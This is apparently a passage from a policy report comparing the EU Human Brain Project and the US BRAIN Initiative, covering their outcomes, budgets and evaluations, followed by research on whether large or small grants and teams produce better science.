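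The 2024 panel was enthusiastic overall but criticized the early work on cognition. That work had produced good papers but no major breakthroughs, and it was unclear whether anyone else in the project used its data. The panel thought the later work was much better connected, but some studies near the end, such as those on the sense of smell and personality traits, had no obvious link to the project's goals.

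In its final phase, from 2020 to 2023, the project combined its platforms into EBRAINS. This was a sensible choice, because a platform can be useful whether or not anyone ever simulates a brain. Even the critics Dayan and Mainen had supported the parts of the project that would deliver data and computing tools. The genome planners had made the same kind of choice when they began with maps. By the end of the project, EBRAINS held more than 1,000 data sets and 225 software applications, and had 8,475 returning users at 1,491 institutions.

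The project's best-known resource is an atlas of the human brain with maps of more than 200 areas. Researchers stained and photographed thin slices of brains from people who had died, then combined the images in three dimensions. Because they used several brains, the atlas shows how much the position of each area varies from person to person. Scientists used it to find six previously unknown areas at the front of the brain. The project also turned two existing designs for brain-like computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, into services that outside researchers can use.

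EBRAINS had difficulty securing funding for the years after 2023. In March 2023 the Commission rejected a €38 million application, then reopened the call in June. The second application succeeded, and a new project began in January 2024 with 59 institutions from 16 countries, according to EBRAINS. The funding covers 2024 to 2026 and comes to nearly €13 million a year, or about €1,500 a year for each returning user.

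In 2026 the platform still has no permanent funding. EBRAINS has a central office and eleven national nodes, which rely on members' contributions and EU grants. In June it began an 18-month project to plan a permanent legal and financial structure. The European Research Executive Agency's *RIs services to support health research, accelerate the green transition* lists a €32 million call for EBRAINS services. The call closed the same month, but the work it pays for will not start until June 2027. If the current grant ends in December 2026, there could be a gap of several months.

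### A trial in epilepsy surgery

The project's most promising medical application is a model called the Virtual Epileptic Patient. When medication doesn't stop a patient's seizures, surgeons can try to remove the part of the brain where they start. Finding that part is difficult, and 40 to 50% of patients still have seizures after surgery. Viktor Jirsa's team in Marseille builds a model of each patient's brain from scans, adjusts it to match recordings of the patient's seizures, and uses it to estimate where the seizures start.

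*Delineating epileptogenic networks using brain imaging data and personalized modeling* reported early results from a retrospective study of 53 patients. About 60% of the regions the model identified were also in the area doctors had identified. This overlap is hard to interpret because the model is meant to improve on the doctors' judgement.

The results for the 25 patients who had surgery are more informative. The researchers compared the regions that the model identified with the regions that surgeons had removed. In patients whose seizures stopped, only about 3% of the model's regions lay outside the removed tissue, compared with about 41% in patients who still had seizures. Surgeons may therefore have left some of the tissue that was causing the seizures. Because there were so few patients and their outcomes were already known, these results justify running a trial but not yet changing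 treatment.

The EPINOV trial began in June 2019 and recruited 356 patients in France. It randomly assigns them to two groups, and surgeons see the model's results for only one. Because the surgeons know which patients have a model, their expectations could affect how they operate, but the random assignment makes this a much stronger test than the earlier study.

In 2024 Pipa and colleagues expected results within months, but the results took longer. At a meeting in 2025, researchers presented two individual cases, and in one the model's output suggested that a smaller operation could have stopped the seizures. According to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, the evaluation phase was due to end in late 2026, with the analysis to follow. A commercial version of the software will need further testing before hospitals can use it.

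If the trial succeeds, the Human Brain Project will deserve only part of the credit. The French national research agency paid for EPINOV with a separate grant of €5.3 million, according to the Institute of Systems Neuroscience's *Closing Ceremony of RHU-EPINOV project* (2023). That is less than 1% of what the flagship cost. Jirsa has said he could not have done the work without EBRAINS, though he now holds a senior post there. The model is also very different from Markram's original idea. It simulates whole brain regions, uses each patient's own data and answers one medical question, and surgeons will know within a few years whether it helps.

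### How the project judged itself

Pipa and colleagues concluded that the project had transformed several fields. They cited more than 3,000 publications, 12 new companies, and targets exceeded on nine of 15 performance indicators.

The project set those indicators itself. It did particularly well on the ones the panel singles out, which count the institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed data and models to it. These counts are reasonable measures of a data platform, and better than counts of papers, because outsiders have no reason to keep using a platform that doesn't help them. But the counts don't measure whether neuroscientists understand the brain any better or whether the simulations predict anything correctly.

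The publications are weaker evidence, as they are for any large programme. The project's 500 researchers published 3,000 papers in ten years, or about six each, at a cost of roughly €200,000 per paper.

The panel's independence is also open to question. Its members were outside experts, and the report states that it reflects only their views. But they wrote it for the Commission department that had created the flagship programme, and the head of that department contributed a glowing foreword. They also say they had observed and evaluated the project over the previous ten years, so they were partly reviewing events they had been involved in.

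The panel made at least one mistake about money when it stated that the project received €607 million "in EU funding". Miryam Naddaf's retrospective, *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, which first appeared in Nature in 2023, gives the same total but attributes only €406 million of it to the EU. Naddaf's figure is much more likely to be right, because the Commission had always planned to pay about half of the €1 billion, and €406 million is close to the €430 million that Frégnac and Laurent reported for the core project. A contribution of €607 million would have been well over half, at a time when the EU was cutting its planned spending on the project.

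According to Naddaf's figures, the EU paid about four-fifths of the half it was meant to contribute, while all other funders together paid about two-fifths of theirs. The mediators had warned in 2015 that national agencies were reluctant to take part, and the shortfall suggests that many stayed reluctant.

Critics were much less impressed by the science. Frégnac, who stayed in the project, told Naddaf, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a physicist at Göttingen who left after signing the 2014 letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years' work and did not see one. David Hansel, another signatory, said the project never had a list of reasonable questions to answer. All three had opposed the project's direction in 2014, so their disappointment is unsurprising. But the panel does not name a conceptual breakthrough either, and it accepts that the human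 brain is still not fully understood.

The original grant proposal promised to build a computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The panel judged the project mainly against the first promise and the critics judged it against the second, which partly explains why they disagree. The infrastructure was in the plan from the start, but politicians and the public had heard mostly about the simulated brain, and it would have been hard to win support for spending a billion euros on a platform for sharing data.

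John Ngai directs the brain programme that the United States launched in 2013 and has no obvious reason to favour a European rival. He thinks the turn to EBRAINS produced a valuable tool, and similar platforms elsewhere do not match its scale. A funder that wanted only this tool could probably have bought it for much less than the flagship cost. The project received €50 million in 2018 for the platform's supercomputing and data storage, and the grant for 2024 to 2026 is €38 million. Together, these come to about 15% of the flagship's cost. The tool would have cost more than that, because much of the platform's data came from research that the rest of the money paid for.

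## The US BRAIN Initiative: competing grants under one plan

In April 2013, about two months after the Human Brain Project won its billion-euro competition, President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies). It pays many separate teams to find better ways of recording, mapping and altering brain activity. NIH, the largest funder, put in about $4.4 billion between 2014 and 2025, several times what the European project cost. The teams have produced maps of brain cells and their connections, but no general theory of how the brain works and few treatments.

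### From an announcement to a plan

The idea grew out of a 2011 workshop backed by three charitable foundations, where scientists proposed a Brain Activity Map to record every signal from every neuron in a brain circuit. In *Mapping the human brain*, a comparison of the American and European programmes, Modic and Feldman note that all but two of the people who published the proposal in 2012 had links to one of the foundations. Obama took up the idea in his February 2013 State of the Union address and justified it by claiming that every dollar spent on the human genome had returned $140.

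Many scientists were sceptical of the BRAIN Initiative, as biologists had been about the genome project. Some doubted that anyone could record every neuron, or would know what to do with the recordings. The science writer John Horgan objected to the comparison with the genome project because biologists had understood the genetic code for decades before they sequenced human DNA, but nobody had worked out an equivalent code for the brain.

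Francis Collins, by then the director of NIH, asked a panel of 15 scientists, led by the neurobiologists Cornelia Bargmann and William Newsome, to decide what the initiative should do. The panel held public workshops and took advice from scientists, patient groups and the public, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Why is The BRAIN Initiative® needed?* It published its plan, *BRAIN 2025*, in June 2014, 14 months after the announcement.

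The panel set seven priority areas: identify the brain's cell types, map their connections, record their activity, alter that activity to see what it causes, develop theories and methods of analysis, study the human brain, and combine all of this. It did not promise to explain the brain by a certain date. Bargmann wanted to concentrate on circuits, groups of connected neurons that work together. Neuroscientists had studied single neurons for 60 years and images of the whole brain for 20, she says in Live Science's *Ambitious Brain-Mapping Project's Science Goals Revealed*, but "somewhere in between is where most cognition occurs".

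The first five years would go mainly to developing technology and the next five to using it. The panel estimated the cost at $4.5 billion over 12 years, according to R&D World's *NIH Embraces Bold Vision for BRAIN Initiative* (2014). An outsider can check some of these goals, such as a census of cell types or a tenfold increase in the number of neurons a device records. Progress on theories is much harder to check, and the panel treated developing them as one of seven priorities.

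### How NIH chooses the projects

Ten of NIH's 27 institutes run the initiative together. Their staff turn the plan's priorities into calls for proposals, and teams propose their own ways of meeting those priorities. Expert reviewers score each application on its scientific and technical merit. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* explains that staff then choose among the high-scoring applications based on NIH's priorities, so a good score does not guarantee a grant. A working group drawn from the institutes' advisory councils coordinates the initiative across NIH, with help from a group of ethics advisers.

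NIH therefore sets the goals centrally and distributes the work. It can decide that it wants better ways to record neurons and then pay for several competing methods. If one fails, NIH loses only that grant. The first awards, in September 2014, spread $46 million over 58 projects.

NIH is only one of the initiative's funders. By 2017 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy, the Food and Drug Administration, two agencies that fund military and intelligence research, and private foundations and companies had joined. Each had its own budget and reasons for taking part.

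Competition between teams depends on how NIH runs its calls for applications. On 31 August 2026 it invited teams of three to six investigators to apply for grants of around $1 million a year to study brain circuits, and gave them 38 days. A former grant holder called that "crazy" in *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026), published by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. Such a short deadline favours scientists who already work together, so it is a poor way to find new teams. In its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, the Senate Appropriations Committee has since told agencies to give applicants at least 60 days for most grants where practicable.

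### Two brain programmes compared

Modic and Feldman describe the European project as highly centralised and the American one as highly decentralised, and argue that such choices about organisation may matter more than the size of the budget. The European project came out of a formal competition, while the American one resulted from a president's decision and much informal lobbying.

Europe's formal competition was not obviously fairer than the American process. Henry Markram sat on the European Commission's technology advisory board in 2009, when the board published two reports that recommended brain imaging and the simulation of life as subjects for large projects. The Commission opened its competition the next year. The American process was less transparent at the start, but Collins then gave the plan to a panel that consulted widely before NIH committed most of the money.

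Other funders also had more reason to join the American programme than the European one. American agencies kept control of their own money, and private partners promised more than $100 million a year. Only 11 countries joined the 2015 call for national money to support the European project, and Germany was not among them.

This freedom makes coordination harder. Rafael Yuste and George Church, who helped propose the Brain Activity Map, warned that a programme with so many agencies could "devolve into a wish list". Modic and Feldman nevertheless found that the American initiative drew much milder criticism than the European one, against which scientists revolted in 2014. They suggest this was partly because people saw the American initiative as a bundle of projects. Opposition to many separate projects is harder to organise, and a neuroscientist who disliked one call could apply to another.

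The comparison cannot show that decentralisation caused the better outcome. Modic and Feldman published it in January 2017, before either programme had produced its main results. The programmes also had different goals. Building one simulation of the brain requires people to agree on a design, while a new microscope and a new electrode can each succeed without the other. If NIH had also promised a simulated brain within ten years, it would have failed even with the money divided among hundreds of teams.

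### A census of brain cells

Some of the initiative's best results came from large, coordinated groups within it. The clearest case is the effort to list the brain's cell types. NIH began with small pilot grants in 2014, then set up a network of laboratories in 2017 and funded it with about $250 million over five years.

The laboratories read which genes each cell was using, and computers grouped cells with similar patterns. Other methods showed where in the brain each group was. In 2023 the network published an atlas of the whole mouse brain, with about 5,300 cell types, and a first draft for the human brain, with more than 3,000. The human draft used more than three million cells from about 100 parts of the brain, but most of the cells came from three donors.

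The number of cell types depends on how finely scientists divide cells. The same human data yield 461 groups at a coarser level and 3,313 at a finer one. ENCODE had a similar problem with its definition of function, but the problem matters less for the cell census because users can choose the level they need and nobody has based a headline claim on the exact number.

This work needed central coordination, because nobody could have combined the results into one atlas if each laboratory had prepared cells in its own way and invented its own names. NIH paid for common archives and standards as well as for the experiments. The pilot grants had let several groups try different methods of classifying cells, so NIH did not need to decide in advance which was best. The genome project had also begun with small competing groups and moved to large-scale production later. In 2022 NIH began a successor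 project to cover the human brain in more detail, with about $500 million over five years.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse brain

MICrONS, short for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, was closer to a central mission. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started it in 2016 and spent about $100 million, with further support from NIH. IARPA hoped that the wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would suggest better designs for machine learning. (Others have since proposed mapping brains for the sake of AI alignment.)

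In the main experiment, three institutions worked in turn on the same piece of tissue. Scientists at Baylor College of Medicine recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos. The Allen Institute in Seattle then cut a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into more than 25,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. A team at Princeton used AI to trace the cells from slice to slice. The map, published in April 2025, contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses.

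Because the researchers had recorded the neurons before mapping them, they could compare what a neuron does with what it connects to. They found that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect, even when they are some distance apart. Earlier studies had seen this in small samples, and MICrONS showed that it holds across layers and regions of the visual cortex. IARPA wanted the map to help develop a new kind of machine learning, but the published findings do not yet include one.

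Separate grants would probably not have produced this result. The slices were useless without the earlier recordings, and the photographs were useless without software to trace cells through them, so each team depended on the others delivering on time. But the goal was limited, and everyone could tell whether the teams had reached it. IARPA also funded three competing teams at the start instead of relying on one design.

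A mouse brain has a volume of roughly 500 cubic millimetres, so mapping all of it at $100 million per cubic millimetre would cost $50 billion. The true figure would be lower, because much of the $100 million was spent on methods that scientists can reuse. Still, the cost must fall a great deal before mapping a whole mouse brain is affordable. In 2023, NIH began spending $150 million over five years on ways to reduce it.

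### The fly brain that many laboratories corrected

The FlyWire project produced the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain in October 2024. It contains 139,255 neurons, about 50 million synapses and more than 8,400 cell types. Until then, complete brain maps existed only for much simpler animals, such as a roundworm with 302 neurons and a fly larva with about 3,000.

FlyWire started with data from Janelia, a research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Scientists there had cut a fly's brain into about 7,000 slices, photographed them and released the images in 2018. With BRAIN Initiative grants, Mala Murthy and Sebastian Seung at Princeton used AI to trace the neurons. The software made many mistakes, such as joining two neurons or splitting one in two, so they built a website where trained volunteers and paid staff could correct them.

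Correcting the map took about 33 person-years. Much of the work came from fly laboratories that needed particular neurons for their own research, and their corrections went straight into the version everyone used. The consortium eventually included 287 researchers from 76 laboratories. The total cost is hard to give because several funders paid for different stages, but at $100,000 per person-year, the corrections alone would cost about $3.3 million.

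FlyWire needed much less central direction than MICrONS, but it depended on shared infrastructure: public images, one common copy of the map, and software that recorded who had changed what. Some of that software also served MICrONS, so money spent on a tightly managed programme helped a loosely organised one. The initiative's emphasis on shared tools made this more likely, though no plan written in 2014 could have specified it.

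### Special money that replaced ordinary money

A programme with hundreds of teams can still depend on one source of money. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which promised NIH a set amount for the initiative each year from fiscal 2017 to fiscal 2026 (ending on 30 September 2026), about $1.5 billion in all. The law covered only NIH's share, so the other agencies still depended on their annual budgets. The ten participating NIH institutes also received money for the initiative that Congress sets each year.

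NIH's total grew from $46 million in 2014 to $400 million in 2018 and $560 million in 2021. These are the later figures, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Regular budget | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

In 2023 the Cures money rose by $298 million, as scheduled, and Congress used the increase to cut the regular budget by $238 million. The total still went up, so the cut did little harm at first. In 2024 the Cures money fell, also as scheduled, but Congress did not restore the regular budget. By 2025 the total was 53% below its 2023 peak.

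Congress had known the Cures amounts since 2016, so it had time to prepare. The Senate tried to return the initiative to its 2023 level in the 2025 budget, but the House did not agree, The Transmitter reported. Congress then funded most of NIH at the previous year's level and cut the special account for brain research and precision medicine by $280 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The neuroscientist Cory Miller estimated that the initiative would lose roughly $1 billion by 2026. Compared with a constant $680 million budget, it lost $888 million from 2024 to 2026.

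Nearly all of the 2026 increase was scheduled Cures money, and Congress added only $4 million to the regular budget, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). Researchers worried that the money would support fewer projects, because NIH had begun to pay for some grants several years in advance.

The last Cures payment has been made, although OpenOMB's *National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke and 1 other account* shows that NIH can keep any unspent part for later years. If the regular budget stays at $234 million, the initiative will have 45% less in 2027 than in 2026, and about a third of what it had in 2023. In March 2026 the American Brain Coalition (2026) asked Congress for $468 million, which would return the regular budget to its 2022 level. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain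 BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations backed the request.

In early December 2026, Congress still has not settled NIH's budget for fiscal year 2027. The White House proposed cutting it by more than 10%, but a House committee rejected this in June and added $100 million, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). The House bill has no Cures money, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*. The Senate has proposed $500 million more for NIH, according to the American Institute of Biological Sciences' *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026). Under either bill, NIH could make up the lost brain money, but only by favouring brain research over other uses. A temporary funding law keeps the government running until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science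 Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

Over 12 years the initiative received almost exactly the $4.5 billion that the panel had asked for, but not in the steady payments of about $500 million a year that the panel wanted for the second half of the plan. NIH made long commitments near the funding peak, including the $500 million cell atlas, and then the initiative's budget fell by half. Cuts like this fall hardest on new applicants, because NIH tries to honour existing grants. Modic and Feldman thought in 2017 that annual budgets gave the American programme useful flexibility, which was reasonable while budgets were rising.

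Political control is a further risk. Joshua Sanes, who sat on the 2014 panel, told The Transmitter that replacing scientific leaders with political ones suggests science will no longer be the main basis for funding decisions. Peer review cannot protect a programme from this if officials can choose among well-reviewed proposals on other grounds.

### Maps without theories

The most serious criticism of the initiative's science is that mapping a brain does not by itself explain how it works. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986, but they still cannot use it to predict everything the worm does. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each connection acts, and it leaves out chemical signals that travel between neurons without a synapse.

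Better measurements may not be enough either. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to an old computer chip that ran games such as Donkey Kong. They had the full wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and could record all of them at once. They also disabled transistors one at a time and found some that stopped only one game. These transistors did general jobs that only that game happened to need, though a neuroscientist might have called the ones that stopped Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors". The methods found many patterns but did not reveal how the chip worked, which engineers already knew.

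Defenders of the initiative reply that tools must come first, because nobody can test a theory of circuits without observing them. The fly connectome gives this reply some support. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple computer model in which every neuron follows the same basic rule. The model predicted which neurons would respond to tastes and which would make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed, and about nine in ten of the predictions they could check were right. The Human Brain Project had wanted to simulate a brain without a connectome. Shiu's small team did something similar for a fly soon after a connectome existed, and could tell where the model failed.

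With BRAIN Initiative money, researchers in San Francisco also built a brain implant for Parkinson's disease that adjusts its stimulation to the patient's brain activity. In a blinded trial, it roughly halved the time patients spent with their most troublesome symptom, compared with ordinary stimulation. This result is promising but preliminary, because the trial had only four patients.

The reply was stronger in 2019 than it is now. NIH had said it would use the tools in the second five years "to make fundamental discoveries about how brain circuits work", according to *NIH Soliciting Feedback on Future Directions for the BRAIN Initiative* (2018) from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, and those years are now over. Budget cuts partly explain why discoveries have come more slowly than maps, but the cuts began only in 2024. The reply would be more convincing if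 each new mapping project had to state in advance what scientists should be able to predict from its map, as they did with Shiu's model.

### What the evaluations can show

NIH's main review came halfway through, when a new working group reported on progress against the plan and on new opportunities (NIH BRAIN Initiative, 2019). The review was useful for revising priorities, and NIH published another roadmap in November 2025. But NIH chose the group to advise on its own programme, and the group's task was to decide what to do next, not whether the money would have done more elsewhere.

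A full evaluation would be difficult because the agencies wanted different things. *BRAIN 2025* has timetables, milestones and cost estimates, but Modic and Feldman note that it mainly reflects NIH's view. MICrONS is a success by NIH's standards, but IARPA might reasonably ask what came of the project's machine learning goals. Modic and Feldman suggest looking for sudden increases in patents and papers on brain mapping. This would show whether the field became more active, but not whether the initiative was the cause.

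As with the Alignment Project, a better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and NIH has scores for thousands of applications. But this would measure only the value of one more grant once the archives, standards and common software existed. The same method can't measure the value of those shared resources, which FlyWire and the cell atlases depended on, because there is no group of similar initiatives that narrowly missed funding.

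## Studies comparing concentrated and dispersed research funding

None of the genome and brain programmes had a control group, so their histories can't show what the same money would have done elsewhere. Some researchers have instead compared scientists who received different amounts of money or different funding terms. Most of these comparisons involve single laboratories with grants of thousands of dollars to a few million, far less than a megaproject costs.

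### Long-term money for a few scientists

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. Four years later the reviewers renewed the grant and wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007.

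*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested whether scientists do better work when their funder tolerates this kind of gamble. It compared NIH's standard grants with appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity. The NIH grants typically lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and ended unless NIH renewed them. HHMI chose people instead of projects, usually for five years at a time, and let them change direction. Its first review was lenient, and scientists who lost their appointment kept some funding for two more years.

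The economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They excluded 49 people who had no good match in the other group and weighted the rest so that the two groups had similar records before the appointments. Using their preferred method, they estimated that an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%.

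The 97% figure is very uncertain. The paper's standard error implies a range from about 23% to about 215%, and the blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true". HHMI did not choose scientists at random, so its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to do their best work. The economists' main reply is that HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing about a third more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before, which one would not expect of people who were simply rising stars. But their total number of papers, estimated by the same methods, was also about a quarter higher, so the share that failed rose only a little.

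HHMI scientists also had more money and, according to Azoulay and colleagues, did not publish more papers per dollar. The study suggests that long, flexible funding helps outstanding scientists produce more important work, but not that it is cheaper. Funders may also have to wait several years to see a benefit, since the two groups had similar output for the first three years and diverged only after four or five.

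HHMI concentrated its money on a few people but let them choose their own questions. Its results are evidence for long grants with few conditions, and provide little evidence for or against centrally directed missions.

### Large grants and small grants

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, asked whether larger grants produce proportionally more science. They studied 374 Canadian university researchers who received standard grants from the same federal council in 2002, and compared each person's funding over four years with their papers and citations. They assumed that a researcher's impact is proportional to funding raised to some power *b*. If *b* is 1, doubling a grant doubles the impact. If *b* is below 1, two small grants achieve more than one large grant of the same total.

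| Value of *b* for each measure | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Total citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

A value of 0.40 means that a researcher with twice the money publishes about 32% more papers. Seven of the 12 values are significantly below 1, which favours small grants. The other five, including all three for total citations, are compatible with 1, where grant size makes no difference. None is significantly above 1, as it would need to be to support large grants.

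Fortin and Currie found that funding explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers on any measure of impact, so impact depended more on the researcher than on the amount of funding. The study was observational, and stronger researchers may have won larger grants, which would make funding look more effective than it is. Researchers whose funding rose in the next four years did not, on average, increase their impact. All the grants were small by American standards, so the study can't show the effect of grants of several million dollars.

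Other studies mostly agree. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles and reviewed 92 on how funders divide money between individuals and groups. Only 24 of these had data on funding and performance, and 28 were opinion pieces or other short comments. Nineteen of the 24 examined grant size, and 17 of those found that larger grants brought worse results, no better results, or gains that levelled off or shrank beyond some point. The other two found that more money helped, but did not check whether the gains shrank.

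The count of 17 includes both studies in which extra money achieved nothing and studies in which it still helped, though less than before. Ten of the 24 studies compared money with output without adjusting for other differences between researchers. More than half of the 92 articles concerned the United States or Canada, and nearly half covered medicine.

The point at which returns diminish also varies greatly. At one NIH institute, laboratories with more than about $300,000 a year produced only slightly more as their funding rose, and those with more than about $750,000 produced less. At another, returns diminished only for grants of more than about $4.5 million, though that figure covers the whole grant rather than one year. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, and that the best size depends on the field.

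### How fixed costs change the answer

A simple illustrative model, not estimated from data, shows why fields differ. Suppose a funder splits a budget *B* equally among *n* projects. Each project must first spend a fixed amount *F* on essentials such as equipment. Its output is then (*B*/*n* − *F*)<sup>*a*</sup>, where *a* is between 0 and 1, so each extra pound adds less than the one before.

Adding a project spreads the money to where it achieves more, but the funder has to pay the fixed cost again. Total output is *n*(*B*/*n* − *F*)<sup>*a*</sup>, which is highest when *n* = *B*(1 − *a*)/*F*. These are the results for a budget of £100 million and *a* = 0.5:

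| Projects | Grant for each | Total output if *F* is £1 million | Total output if *F* is £25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 million | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| 2 | £50 million | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | £33.3 million | 17.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | £10 million | 30.0 | 0 |
| 50 | £2 million | 50.0 | 0 |
| 90 | £1.1 million | 30.0 | 0 |

The funder should back 50 projects if each has a fixed cost of £1 million, but only two if the fixed cost is £25 million. At the higher cost, even four projects would produce nothing, because the fixed cost would use up each project's entire grant.

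The best size for a grant is *F*/(1 − *a*), which in this example is twice the fixed cost. The total budget doesn't affect it, so a funder whose budget doubles should back twice as many projects and keep the grants the same size. A problem's importance is therefore a reason for a larger budget, but only high fixed costs, or returns that barely diminish, are a reason for larger projects.

The model also helps interpret the Canadian results. At the best grant size, a 1% increase in a grant raises its output by exactly 1%, so *b* is 1. A lower *b* means the grants are already too large. If the Canadian figures reflect the effect of money, most of them suggest that even these modest grants were at or above the best size.

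### Do small teams make bigger discoveries?

Advocates of small projects often cite *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), in which Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They concluded that small teams tend to open new directions while large teams develop existing ones.

They measured this with a disruption index, which is based on the idea that after a really new paper appears, scientists cite it and stop citing the work it was based on. If *x* later papers cite only the new paper, *y* cite both it and something in its reference list, and *z* cite only works from the list, the score is (*x* − *y*)/(*x* + *y* + *z*). It runs from −1 for work that purely develops earlier research to 1 for work that replaces it.

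Critics argue that the length of a paper's reference list distorts its score. Later authors have many more chances to cite one of a paper's references if it lists 60 than if it lists ten, which raises *y* and *z* and lowers the score. Large teams tend to cite more papers. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, adjusted for changes in citation habits and found that disruption rises slightly with team size. The difference between teams of two and 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that the advantage of small teams remains after such adjustments, and that counting only five years of citations can hide it.

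Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran many equally defensible analyses, instead of choosing one, to test whether larger teams score lower on disruption. They found that larger teams do score lower, but by so little that the practical relevance "seems questionable".

Huang and Xie reopened the argument in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, a study of 47 million papers. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, large teams scored as more disruptive than small ones. They then designed a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The average score on this index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index was also much better than the old one at identifying papers that had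 won Nobel Prizes and other honours.

Later that month Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, pointed out a serious problem with the new index. A reference can bring a paper's score below zero only if the reference has more than half as many citations as the paper. Most references have few citations, so almost any famous paper gets a high score. For example, a 1995 paper reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, from sodium atoms soon after another team had made one from rubidium. The paper extended the earlier discovery, and it scores −0.55 on the old index but +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

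This probably explains much of the new index's success with prize-winning papers, which tend to be famous. It may also explain why large teams score well on it, since their papers usually attract more citations. But the reply by Lin and colleagues, who include one of the claim's original authors, does not fully support the 2019 claim. It shows that among papers with equally long reference lists, teams are more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental work. It does not show that teams are less likely to produce strongly disruptive work, and large teams could produce more of both.

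This research is a poor basis for a funding decision, because the effect is small and its direction depends on the index used. It also doesn't address the choice between grants and missions, since a consortium of 500 scientists can contain a hundred teams of five. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, notes in The Conversation that the 2019 effect appears among teams of one to ten people.

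### Ten approaches or one

James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, drew a broader lesson from it in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*. He said funders should "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and back many small, largely disconnected efforts. The case for this approach does not depend on the disruption index.

Suppose a funder backs ten approaches to a problem, each with a 10% chance of success. If the approaches are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%, so the chance of at least one success is 65%. If they all rely on the same assumption and so succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is only 10%. If these two situations are equally likely, the chance is 38%. In all three cases, the average number of successes is one, but a funder that needs only one working method is much more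 likely to get it if the approaches are independent.

If ten independent approaches each have a 10% chance of success, a single project with all the money would need a 65% chance to match them. But smaller budgets may lower the odds of each approach. If splitting the money cut each chance from 10% to 1%, the ten together would have a 9.6% chance of producing a success, slightly worse than one fully funded project at 10%.

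Using Canadian data, Fortin and Currie estimate that the most-cited paper of a researcher with twice the average funding has 58% more citations than the most-cited paper of a researcher with average funding. But two researchers with average funding cost the same as one with twice the average, and the single researcher's most-cited paper had 14% fewer citations than the pair's most-cited paper.

Even 60 grants may fund only a few distinct approaches if reviewers prefer conventional proposals. A centrally run program can also fund competing methods, as MICrONS did at first.

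### Getting scientists to change subject

A mission has to attract people to its goal, which can be expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded to NIH calls for research on particular topics. Myers found that it takes a substantial amount of money to move a scientist even slightly away from their usual work. But the calls also seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

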